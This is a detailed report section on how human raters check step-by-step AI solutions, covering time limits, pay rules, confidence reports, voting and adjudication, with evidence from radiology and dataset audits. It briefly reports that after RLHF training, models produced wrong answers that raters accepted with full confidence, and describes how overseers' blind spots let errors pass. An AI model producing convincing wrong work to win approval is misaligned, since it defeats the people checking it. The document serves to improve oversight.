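A rater who looks things up can also miss an error in how a solution applies a rule. A textbook can confirm that a theorem exists, but the rater still has to check that the problem meets the theorem's conditions. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study faced a similar difficulty. The researchers had written or adapted the questions so that a search for the exact wording wouldn't find the answer, and participants had to apply what they found to an unfamiliar case in a specialised field.

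But looking things up can correct a misconception that re-derivation would repeat. A rater who misremembers the result about remainder 3 could rework the proof several times and make the same mistake each time. Reading the precise statement of that result would expose the mistake. Raters should therefore write down the rule they think a step uses before looking it up, so that they test a specific claim instead of confirming a general impression. They should then compare the conditions in their version with the exact wording, one by one.

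What to ask of raters depends on the step. For a calculation, they can enter their own result before comparing it with the solution's. For an inference, they can name the rule or give a short argument, and for a general claim they can try to find a counterexample. Solving the whole problem first takes the most time and is reasonable only when raters can usually succeed, as with short problems that have definite answers. If their working disagrees with the solution, they should find the first line where the two differ and decide which is wrong. If they can't decide, the step should go to another rater along with their working.

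## How much time raters get

Re-deriving a step takes longer than reading it, so a protocol that requires raters to do this has to give them enough time. A rater with three minutes for the 16-step greatest-common-factor solution has about 11 seconds per step. That may be enough to multiply 32 by 10,000 and find the mistake in step 3, but it leaves little time to count the factors of 2 and 5 in 20! as well.

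Projects control how long raters spend through hard limits on each item, minimum times, pay structure and session length. None of the step-rating projects described here varied any of these and measured the effect on how many errors raters caught. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from radiology.

### Limits, minimum times, pay and sessions

Under a hard time limit, raters who read in order can run out of time before the last steps, and those who plan for the limit skim everything. The errors most likely to get through are those that come late or that raters can find only by working through the step. In the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, the models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps, so a rater who ran out of time early would have seen mostly sound work.

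Setting the same time limit for every solution also gives raters less time per step on long ones. Yang and colleagues found that solutions averaged 7 steps for grade-school problems and 26 for AIME problems. At those lengths, a five-minute limit would give raters about 43 seconds per step for the grade-school problems and 12 for the AIME problems.

A minimum time stops raters from submitting labels before they could have read the solution. It can't make them check the solution, because a rater who has already decided can wait until the time is up. It also delays a careful rater who finds an obvious error in the first line. A project can get most of the benefit by instead recording times and reviewing labels submitted implausibly fast.

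When raters are paid per item, they earn less per hour if they spend longer checking. At $3 per solution, a rater who spends 5 minutes on each earns $36 an hour, and one who spends 15 minutes earns $12. In first-error marking, the unit of payment may also influence which mistakes raters make. A fixed amount per solution rewards false alarms, because raters finish sooner if they flag an early step. Payment per step rewards misses, since flagging an early step ends the rater's pay for that solution.

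Hourly pay removes both incentives, but raters then have no financial reason to work quickly. Setting a daily quota to speed them up brings back the pressure of pay per item.

Session length affects raters' attention more than the time they get per solution does. A rater who gets ten minutes for every solution may still read the fortieth less carefully than the fourth.

### Time spent in different projects

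Published rating times vary widely. Students in the display experiment by Zhou and colleagues took about a minute to judge a grade-school solution. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an older project, had expert judges look for errors in step-by-step reasoning by language models of the GPT-3 era. They spent 754 seconds per session of up to five examples, or at least two and a half minutes per example.

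In the sample record in the *PRM800K* repository, the rater spent 278 seconds on the greatest-common-factor solution. The rater gave seven labels in that time, including those for the alternative third steps, an average of about 40 seconds per label. By contrast, Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of work on 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.

| Project | Material | Time per solution | Time per step |
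|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Grade-school problems, 4–7 steps | 58–65 seconds | about 8–16 seconds |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Varied reasoning tasks | at least 2.5 minutes | not comparable |
| *PRM800K*, one record | Competition-style problem | 4.6 minutes, stopping at step 3 | 40 seconds per label |
| Pandit and colleagues | Olympiad problems | 2.5 hours | 16 minutes |

The olympiad figures include three rounds of review after the initial labelling. If all four passes had been equally long, each would have taken about 38 minutes per solution, or 4 minutes per step.

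These figures don't show what extra time achieves. Raters spent about 150 times as long on the olympiad solutions as on the grade-school ones, but the olympiad solutions were also harder, and most of the people judging them had advanced degrees in mathematics.

Comparing fast and slow raters within one project is also misleading. Raters spend longer on difficult solutions and miss more errors in them, which can make extra time look harmful. When raters mark only the first error, those who catch an early mistake also stop early, which distorts the comparison in a different way. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students using the graph were slightly faster than those reading plain text and located more errors, but the display could account for both results. Measuring the effect of time requires giving similar raters different amounts of time for the same solutions.

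### Reading speed and missed findings in radiology

Radiologists search scans for abnormalities that may not be there, so like step raters, they can miss real problems or flag false ones. The comparison is loose because a tumour is visible on the scan, while a false inference may look exactly like a true one.

In a pilot experiment, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when hurried. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), though a test that treats all the readings as independent overstates the evidence from five people. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a similar warning from the radiologists Muroff and Berlin, who found that many papers on the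 subject used few readers and few scans.

A much larger set of records suggests that extra time has only a small effect when readers choose their own pace. *Computed tomographic colonography* compares radiologists who looked for polyps in CT scans of the colon. It measures speed by how long each radiologist spent on scans they called normal, an average of 30.5 minutes over 4,862 examinations. This excludes the extra time it takes to examine and report a polyp.

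Radiologists who spent 16% longer on normal scans had a detection rate about 1% higher. If that relationship held over a wide range, doubling the time would raise detection by only 5% or 6%. More careful radiologists may also work more slowly, which would explain some of the 1% difference.

The two results are compatible if making people work faster than their natural pace does more harm than slowing them down does good. This is only a plausible reading, because the results come from different scans and study designs. If it is right, a rating project should focus more on avoiding time limits that rush raters than on persuading them to take longer.

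Other records show no link between time and mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of control reports with reports in which someone later found a discrepancy. CT reports with discrepancies had taken 25.8 minutes on average, and the controls 25.0. But there were only 27 CT examinations and the times varied widely, so a true difference of eight minutes in either direction would fit the data. The comparison also couldn't account for interruptions.

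How readers use their time can matter more than how much they have. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, four radiologists read lung scans both alone and with another reader's marks. Their average reading times were 6.2 to 8.6 minutes with the marks, down from 7.0 to 12.4 minutes without them. With the marks, they also found more of the real abnormalities but raised more false alarms.

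### Long sessions and busy shifts

People who read medical images may become less inclined to report anything as a session goes on. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes an analysis of five sets of readings. In two of them, readers caught a smaller share of real abnormalities later in the session, and in two they correctly passed a larger share of healthy cases. A step rater who tired in the same way would miss more wrong steps but raise fewer false alarms, so anyone checking only the false alarms would think the rater was improving.

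The largest effect came from a set of 100 chest CT scans, each with many images and a time limit. This pattern did not appear in sets of 27 to 50 mammograms, and in sets of 27, readers caught more as they went on. The researchers cautioned that differences between the cases might explain some of the results. We can't derive a maximum number of solutions per session from these figures, but they suggest that long sessions and tight time limits are a bad combination.

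Comparing whole shifts probably overstates the effect of workload on errors. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 examinations on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. But a shift with more examinations offers more chances to make a mistake, even if each examination is equally risky. If errors were rare and equally likely on every examination, this alone would produce the gap of 12.5 if the number of examinations per shift had a standard deviation of about 21. That is a wide spread, but shifts do vary, so this effect probably explains at least part of the gap.

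In the same records, shifts with errors of perception, where the radiologist failed to see something, averaged 49.5 examinations, while those with errors of interpretation averaged 43.3. Busy shifts offer more chances for both kinds of error, so the difference suggests that a heavy workload affects perception more than interpretation. The equivalent in step-level rating would be a rater who skimmed over a wrong step they could have recognised.

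### Whether longer review only makes raters reject more

More time may also make raters suspicious of sound steps, so catching more errors does not by itself show that the extra time improved their judgement.

In the colon scans, radiologists who took longer detected somewhat more, and the share of their positive findings that were real was not clearly related to their time. This is mildly reassuring, because that share should have fallen if they were only more suspicious in general. The lung scans were less encouraging, because correct detections and false alarms rose together. However, the other reader's marks were what changed there, and reading time fell.

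Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, also found that AI judges reviewing longer stretches of an AI agent's planned actions caught more errors but wrongly rejected more sound plans. The judges were best at telling sound plans from flawed ones when the stretches were short. The experiment varied how much the judges read at once, not how long they spent on it, so it is weak evidence about giving a human rater ten minutes instead of five.

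Extra time also can't replace knowledge that a rater lacks. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers were no more accurate than the model after 20 minutes of research per question.

### The five-minute check in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how errors can remain in a dataset when reviewers may skip the slowest checks. The test has 2,500 questions, each with an answer and most with a rationale, the contributor's worked explanation. Expert reviewers scored the submissions, spending an estimated three to five minutes on each.

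Under the instructions, reviewers didn't have to check an answer if solving the question would take them more than five minutes, or verify the full rationale if that would take longer than five minutes. They could also score a question "Unsure". Because the test was meant to contain very hard questions, this rule excused reviewers from checking many of the answers that most needed it, though such a rule is understandable when specialists have to review thousands of submissions.

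Later audits found many problems. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's answers with published literature. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

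Phan and colleagues report lower figures from later audits of their own dataset. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The share was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference between these figures and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how each audit defined a bad answer.

The most thorough re-examination, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered every question, combining expert review with repeated attempts by AI models. It passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of original answers that were right may be higher than the 27% passed unchanged, because some repairs changed only the rationale and many uncertain questions may be sound.

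The rationales were worse than the answers. Among mathematics questions that did not pass unchanged, 59.6% of the answers were valid but 65.9% of the rationales were invalid. These shares add up to 125.5%, so for at least a quarter of those questions, human experts too had written a valid answer with a faulty rationale. Some of the faults were missing information or bad notation instead of false statements, but a project that used these rationales as reference solutions would pass the faults on to its raters.

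One of the repaired questions shows why reading an explanation may not be enough. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model decides whether to accept it. The question asks how often the target accepts when both are the same model. According to the original rationale, the target would not always accept, because different calculations on the hardware give slightly different results.

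That explanation supports a wrong answer, though it sounds knowledgeable and such hardware differences do exist. The method accepts a proposal with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the target model and the draft model, respectively, give to the proposed text. For identical models *p* equals *q*, so the correct answer is exactly 1. A reviewer could find the mistake in a minute by writing down the formula, but might approve the wrong answer after only reading the rationale.

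The audits don't prove that the short review caused the errors, because no comparable set of questions received a longer review. Many of the errors could have come from the way the organisers selected questions. They accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it correctly, and a question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes that test, because a model that solves it is marked wrong.

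Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the 5 faulty questions and 19 of the 95 sound ones would remain, so the faulty share would rise from 5% to 21% before any person looked at the questions.

This makes the light check harder to justify, since the selection process had concentrated errors in the pool the reviewers were checking. The same can happen in step-level rating. A project that selects solutions because a reward model scored them highly, as PRM800K did, concentrates plausible errors, so it should allow more time per solution than it would for a random sample.

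More work on a question can also reveal faults that a first review missed. Yeadon and colleagues had already screened the test's physics questions by hand, but they dropped another 11 of 90 while labelling the solutions. Some of these were inconsistent or impossible to answer as written.

### When a rater runs out of time

A rating form needs an option for unfinished work, separate from "sound" and "wrong". In PRM800K, a rater who was stuck could choose "give up" and move on to the next problem. According to the repository, this option was for problems that were taking too long or had unclear instructions. Raters could separately report a broken problem.

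A project would do better to record the reasons for giving up separately, because they require different responses. If a rater needed more time, they can return to the solution later. If they lacked the knowledge, someone else has to judge it, and if the instructions were unclear, the project has to correct them. Zhai and colleagues similarly note the source of the uncertainty in their 689 uncertain questions and the expertise needed to resolve it.

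How the project counts unfinished solutions can change its results considerably. Suppose raters see 100 flawed solutions, catch the error in 60, accept 20 and give up on 20. The miss rate is 25% if the project drops the unfinished solutions, and 40% if the form records them as sound because they have no flag. Dropping them also removes many of the hardest solutions, so a test set built from the rest would be easier than the original sample.

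In first-error marking, the form should save the last step the rater judged. If someone gives up at step 9, their labels on the first eight steps may still be useful, but the project can't treat the rest as correct. Raters paid per item also need partial payment for the time they spent before giving up. Without it, they earn more by guessing than by admitting they couldn't finish, but full payment would encourage them to give up on anything difficult.

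A project can choose its time limit by first timing a few raters who work without one. The times for solutions they accepted are the most useful, because raters have to read those to the end. The limit should be long enough for nearly all of these solutions and should increase with the number and difficulty of the steps. When time runs out, warning raters and letting them continue is safer than cutting them off automatically. Each rater should also get the solutions in a different random order, so that the same ones don't always come at the end of a session.

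## Asking raters how confident they are

A rater who finishes a solution in time may still doubt some of the labels. If the form asks only for a verdict, a guess looks the same as a careful judgement. A project that also asks about confidence can send doubtful labels to a second rater, give confident raters more weight when it combines votes, or let raters abstain instead of guessing. These uses depend on raters being less confident when they are wrong, which is least likely to hold for plausible errors.

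### Doubt, neutrality and probability

An "unsure" flag records how confident the rater is, so it differs from a neutral label like the one in PRM800K, which is a judgment about the step. A rater can be certain that the first step of the greatest-common-factor solution is neutral, since it only restates the goal. But a rater who can't tell whether step 3 of the false proof about primes is true should mark it "unsure" rather than neutral, because the whole argument depends on that step.

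A probability carries more information than a flag, since some raters will flag a slight doubt and others only a serious one. The form has to make clear what the probability refers to. Wen and colleagues asked how confident raters were that the model's output was correct, with five options from 0% to 100%. On that scale, 25% means the rater is 75% confident that the output is wrong. Wen and colleagues counted 50% as a rejection, so wrong outputs that raters were unsure about don't count as accepted.

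Confidence in a step also differs from confidence in a solution. If a rater is 95% sure of each of ten steps, and the chances of error are independent, they should be only about 60% sure that the whole solution is sound. Asking for a number at every step would be slow. A simpler method is to have raters give one probability for the whole solution and let them flag any step as "unsure". A rater who reports an error can also say how likely they are to have marked the right step.

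### Pay that rewards honest reports

A scoring rule bases a rater's score or pay on the probability they reported and the true outcome. The rule is strictly proper if raters expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. To use one, a project needs to mix in some solutions whose correct verdict it already knows.

Some payment rules that look fair reward raters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a project pays $10 times the probability the rater assigned to the true outcome. A rater who believes that a solution is 70% likely to be sound expects $5.80 from reporting 70%, but $7.00 from reporting 100%.

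The quadratic score corrects this. If *r* is the reported probability that the solution is sound, and *o* is 1 for a sound solution and 0 for a flawed one, the project pays $10 × [1 − (*o* − *r*)²]. The same rater now does best by being honest:

| Reported probability | Pay if sound | Pay if flawed | Expected pay at 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
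| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

A rater whose confidence is *p* but who reports *r* gives up $10 × (*r* − *p*)² in expected pay. Small exaggerations therefore cost little. For example, a rater who is 70% confident but reports 80% loses 10 cents on average.

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues used a different rule. The next table compares it with a quadratic rule that has the same $9 maximum:

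| Confidence in own verdict | Wen and colleagues: right | Wen and colleagues: wrong | Quadratic: right | Quadratic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $9.00 | $0.00 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $8.44 | $3.94 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 | $6.75 | $6.75 |

Under Wen and colleagues' rule, raters maximize their expected pay by always reporting 100% confidence. If a rater believes their verdict has probability *q* of being right, their expected pay is 9*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 8*q* dollars, for reporting 100% and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q* dollars, for reporting 75%. The first amount is larger whenever *q* is above one sixth, and with only two possible verdicts, a rater can always choose one they think is at least 50% likely. Even a pure guess earns an average of $5 at 100%, compared with $3 at 75% and $2 for "unsure".

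A rater who wanted to maximise pay would therefore report complete certainty every time, however unsure they were. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not proper. They wanted to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and they warn against treating the reports as true probabilities.

They discouraged "unsure" answers because, under the quadratic rule, a rater could give one for every step without reading and still collect three-quarters of the maximum. But a project can't pay very little for "unsure" and still expect honest answers. If a fully confident report earns $9 when right and $1 when wrong, a 50/50 guess earns $5 on average, so "unsure" has to pay more than $5 to be the better choice for a rater who doesn't know.

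### Paying raters to skip what they don't know

A project that only needs to know whether a rater's confidence is above a cut-off can let raters skip questions. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a pay rule under which workers do best by answering only when their confidence is above a chosen threshold *T*. The bonus depends on hidden questions with known answers. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1/*T*, each skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker has probability *q* of being right, answering multiplies the expected bonus by *q*/*T*, which raises it only if *q* is greater than *T*.

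Suppose the threshold is 75%, there are five hidden solutions and the maximum bonus is $10. A rater who gets all five right earns $10, and one who gets three right and skips two earns $5.63. A rater who skips all five earns $2.37, and one who gets any wrong earns no bonus. Such a harsh penalty is fair only if the correct verdict on each hidden solution is beyond dispute.

Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule both makes honest skipping the best policy and pays the minimum to workers who get every attempted hidden question wrong. They also show that a project can't pay the minimum to workers who skip everything as well, because those who know nothing would then have no reason to skip. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) also concludes that workers need pay for choosing "unsure", and notes that the same budget then buys fewer labels.

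Shah and Zhou tried their rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of nine tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing speech, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the new rule, and 35 reported confidence levels under an extended version of it. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost. In most comparisons, majority votes were also more accurate when workers could skip questions, and in many of them the error rate fell by half or more. The experiment changed the answer form and the pay together, so it doesn't show what a skip button would achieve without the bonus.

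Raters may also ignore an "unsure" option. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research to argue that the option identifies difficult items without encouraging low effort, but PRM800K's raters rarely used their equivalent flag. AI judges may report uncertainty even less often. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), none of a panel's 1,511 individual rulings had confidence low enough to count as "not sure".

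Shah and Zhou's theory assumes that workers know how likely they are to be right. One of their simulations relaxed this assumption by adding random noise to the link between confidence and accuracy, which made workers underconfident about as often as overconfident. A plausible error, however, pushes raters towards overconfidence. Even under a perfect pay rule, a rater who believes a wrong step is correct will honestly report high confidence in it.

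### Mistakes that raters are sure about

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters accepted more of the question-answering model's wrong answers with 100% confidence after it was trained with RLHF. They also approved more wrong programs from the trained programming model, but the increase was mostly in approvals given with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters hesitated to call any program free of bugs because they knew the programming problems were hard.

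They describe these results as preliminary, but the pay rules don't explain them. In question answering, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they reported, so they gained nothing by exaggerating it. In programming, they often chose 75% even though 100% paid better. Reviewing every verdict below 100% confidence would have caught many of the bad programs, but not the wrong answers that raters accepted with 100% confidence.

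Experts also overlook errors without feeling unsure. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with backgrounds in olympiad mathematics graded more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. They could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, but they marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. When two judges graded the same proof, they disagreed 9.6% of the time, mostly because one of them had overlooked an error.

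Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this disagreement that each judge gets about 5% of verdicts wrong. Even if every uncertain verdict were wrong, the uncertainty marks would cover at most about 60% of the mistakes. If half were wrong, the figure would be 30%. The 5% estimate may be too low because it assumes that judges err independently. When two judges miss the same error, they agree, so their mistakes don't show up as disagreement.

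Psychologists have studied the same problem with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) compared three such problems with general-knowledge questions in two experiments with a total of 149 students. Students were about as confident in their wrong answers to the tricky problems as in their right answers to the general-knowledge questions. In the second experiment, they thought they had solved an average of 2.34 of the three problems, but they had solved 1.69.

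Participants were still more confident on the tricky problems when they were right, so their confidence held some information. In a third experiment, Mata used similar problems with no tempting answer, and people were less confident in their wrong answers than they were on the tricky problems. If step raters behave the same way, reviewing only labels below a fixed level of confidence would find steps that are hard to judge but miss misleading ones. The parallel is imperfect because these participants solved problems instead of checking someone else's solution.

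Behrendt, Clark and colleagues used a task closer to step rating in *Relation of life sciences students' metacognitive monitoring to neural activity* (2024). Fifty students judged whether diagrams of biological systems contained errors. They were right 65% of the time and confident about 75% of the time. They were confident more often when they were right, but they were still confident in more than half of their wrong judgements. A second reviewer who saw only the judgements students were unsure about would have missed most of the mistakes.

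Confidence is a better guide to accuracy in some other tasks. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people tried to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7, so nearly one in five of their most confident judgements was still wrong. Mata's results may differ because a tempting answer gives people a strong impression, which an ambiguous photograph does not.

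Studies of people checking AI answers are less encouraging. For one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), reported confidence was 93.8% but accuracy was 47.8%. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people given AI explanations caught fewer wrong answers but remained highly confident. Checking doesn't necessarily help, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers after researching them.

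### Using confidence without trusting it

Overconfidence is especially harmful when a project weights votes by confidence. If raters' errors are independent, the right weight for each vote is the log odds that the rater is correct. Suppose one rater accepts a solution with 95% confidence and two reject it with 60% confidence each. The acceptance has a weight of 2.94 and the rejections have a combined weight of 0.81, so the solution is accepted. But if raters who report 95% confidence are right only 65% of the time, the acceptance should have a weight of 0.62, and the solution should be rejected.

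*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes research in which annotators' confidence reports made combined labels more accurate, but it also cites evidence that unskilled annotators overestimate their ability. A project should therefore weight each rater's labels by how often that rater has been right at the reported level of confidence, measured on solutions with known verdicts.

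Reviewing confident labels as well as doubtful ones shows how many errors the raters are missing. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for AI answers. They group the answers by the models' own confidence, check a random sample from every group, and weight each group's result by its size. The resulting accuracy estimate is unbiased even if the confidence is badly calibrated.

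The method would work the same way for raters. Suppose raters accept 1,000 solutions, 800 confidently and 200 with doubts, and that 5% of the first group and 20% of the second are flawed. Each group contains 40 flawed solutions, so reviewing only the doubtful group would find at most half of the 80. A random check of 80 confident and 20 doubtful acceptances would find about four flawed solutions in each sample, and the weighted estimate of the overall flaw rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. A real audit would need larger samples because such small counts are noisy. It would miss flawed solutions outside the samples, but it would show whether the confident group needed a full review.

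How a project divides its checks among the groups affects the accuracy of its estimate. In simulations with 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, Choi and colleagues' estimates had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when checks were divided in proportion to group size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped slightly with proportional checks and made the estimate worse with equal numbers.

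### Whether asking changes the verdict

Asking for a judgement and a confidence level in a single question can make the judgement less accurate. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, briefly showed students two squares of dots and asked which had more. Students were correct 79.2% of the time when they chose left or right, but 71.3% of the time when they chose between options such as "definitely left" and "maybe left". When they chose a side first and then reported their confidence separately, they were correct 79.8% of the time, about the same as with no confidence question. An earlier experiment with the combined options found a smaller drop, from 78% to 75%.

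Asking people to rate their confidence has had mixed effects on how well they do reasoning tasks. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews experiments in which people solved pattern puzzles. In one, those who rated their confidence solved more. In another, the ratings helped people who already trusted their reasoning and harmed the performance of those who didn't. Studies of general-knowledge questions found no effect, nor did the three-year study of schoolchildren in *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?*.

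The wording may explain some of this. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) found that the word "confident" changed performance, even in a question unrelated to the puzzle. Rewording the question to avoid the word removed the effect.

None of these experiments tested people on finding errors in written reasoning, so the effect on step raters is unknown. Until someone measures it, it is safer to ask raters for their verdict first and then ask separately how likely that verdict is to be right.

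## How many raters, how expert, and how disagreements are settled

A label from a rater who is confident but wrong looks like any other label. Projects usually address this by having a second person judge the same solution, but they then need a rule for disagreements. They can take a majority vote, re-examine anything a rater flags, or have someone review and settle the dispute (adjudication). Under any of these rules, extra raters help only with errors that some of them can see.

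### When raters need expertise

Raters without special training are good enough to judge solutions to simple puzzles. Tyen and colleagues had at least three of them judge each solution and kept the majority label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.979 and 0.998 on the four tasks. Agreement was so high that almost any one of the raters would have given the same labels as the majority.

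In 2022, Golovneva and colleagues found it hard to get accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even when paying them an average of more than $30 an hour, and relied on five expert annotators instead.

Lack of knowledge may not be the whole reason. Tyen and colleagues chose puzzles with unambiguous mistakes and asked only whether each step was correct. Golovneva and colleagues used arithmetic, reading and common-sense problems, and their form had nine yes-or-no questions, including whether a step's language sounded unnatural and whether the step repeated earlier information. Their crowd workers could have done badly because the questions were numerous and vague. A project whose crowd workers do badly should try a simpler form before paying for experts.

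Raters of olympiad proofs or research-level physics need to know the subject, however good the rating form is. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Yeadon and colleagues used physicists with relevant expertise, but could get only 174 of the 237 solutions labelled. Across the main study, including questions later excluded, the physicists returned 204 annotations on 198 different solutions, so at most six solutions were labelled by a second physicist. Projects that need scarce experts often have to choose between labelling more solutions and labelling each one twice.

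### Disagreement among experts

Expertise helps most with clear mistakes. In Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking experiment, mathematicians rejected arguments containing them more reliably than students did. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) reports no significant difference between the two groups on arguments whose validity was debatable, but with only 30 participants, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

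Professional mathematicians can disagree even about elementary material. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an undergraduate calculus argument was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

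That result comes from a single argument, and other arguments produce much less dispute. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but had a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. They also knew that many colleagues might not share their view of the unusual ones.

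Raters can therefore disagree because one of them overlooked a mistake or because they have different standards. Pointing out the mistake should settle the disagreement if one rater overlooked it, but only a clearer guideline can settle a disagreement about standards. If the project takes a vote instead, the label depends partly on which raters it recruited. On the calculus argument, a panel of applied mathematicians would have been more likely to vote "valid" than one of pure mathematicians.

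### What voting does to misses

Suppose three raters judge a flawed solution independently and each has probability *m* of missing the error. A majority vote accepts the solution if at least two miss it, which happens with probability *m*²(3 − 2*m*). If each rater misses 40% of errors, the majority still misses 35%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so a majority vote reduces a false-alarm rate of 10% to about 3%.

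Majority voting is therefore much better at removing false alarms than at catching errors that many people miss. If *m* is above 50%, a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single rater. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment missed the omission in about 61% of the chains that had one. If every omission were equally hard to notice, a majority vote of three such readers would miss about 66%.

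Voting also discards the reasons behind each verdict. Suppose two raters accept the false proof about primes, and a third points out that 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 but its only prime factor, 3, does not. The proof passes by two votes to one, even though the counterexample takes seconds to check and the other two raters had merely found no error.

If a flag from any of the three raters sends a solution to review, an error goes undetected only when all three miss it. If the raters err independently and each misses 40% of errors, all three will miss 6% of them. The rule also sends more sound solutions to review. If each rater wrongly flags 10% of sound solutions, at least one of the three will flag 27% of them.

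These figures change sharply if some errors fool everyone. Suppose that each rater still misses 40% of errors overall, but that 30% of errors are invisible to all of them. They then miss one in seven of the remaining errors. The table compares the two cases, with false alarms independent in both:

| Rule | Errors missed, independent raters | Errors missed, 30% fool everyone | Sound solutions flagged |
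|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Two raters, any flag counts | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Three raters, majority vote | 35% | 34% | 3% |
| Three raters, any flag counts | 6% | 30% | 27% |
| Three raters, adjudicator settles splits | 14% | 33% | 3% |

The last row assumes that unanimous verdicts stand and that the adjudicator decides 90% of the split cases correctly. Under these assumptions, adjudication wrongly flags the same share of sound solutions as a majority vote. It cuts misses by more than half if the raters are independent, but hardly at all if they share a large blind spot, because the adjudicator never sees errors that every rater missed.

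When raters share a blind spot, a third rater also adds little. Under the any-flag rule, the second rater reduces misses from 40% to 31%, and the third only to 30%. The money for a third rater might be better spent giving the first two more time or finding a second rater who makes different mistakes.

Another weakness of the any-flag rule is that a single rater who flags nearly everything would send almost every solution to the adjudicator, whatever the other raters thought. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, the AI judge that flagged the most solutions flagged 94.5% of them when it did not see the reference answer. A majority vote would limit the effect of such a rater.

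Voting on each step separately can produce a verdict that no rater gave. If three raters all reject a solution but each blames a different step, at least two of them will have marked each step correct, so the majority labels will show no error. This could easily happen, because the annotators in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot agreed on which step was wrong much less often than on whether there was an error. A project should settle whether a solution contains an error before settling which step is wrong.

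### Errors that fool everyone

High agreement between raters can result from a shared blind spot. In the example above, two independent raters would give the same verdict on 52% of flawed solutions. If 30% of errors fool everyone, they would agree on 83%, even though neither is any better at finding errors.

A majority vote can add little when the judges are alike. Pandit and colleagues had a small AI model judge each solution 32 times with little reasoning effort, then took majority votes over samples of 4 to 16 runs. The votes were hardly better than a single run. When the same model reasoned for longer, its score (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones) rose from 59.7 to 70.9.

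Pandit and colleagues suggest that careful thought about each step is more useful than several rushed judgements. Runs of one model are likely to repeat the same mistakes, which would also explain the result. People differ more than those runs do, so a vote among people should help more, but the experiment can't show how much.

Raters may share blind spots because they learned the same misconception or use the same tools. Pandit and colleagues let annotators consult language models. If an annotator and a reviewer ask the same model about a doubtful lemma, both can accept the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

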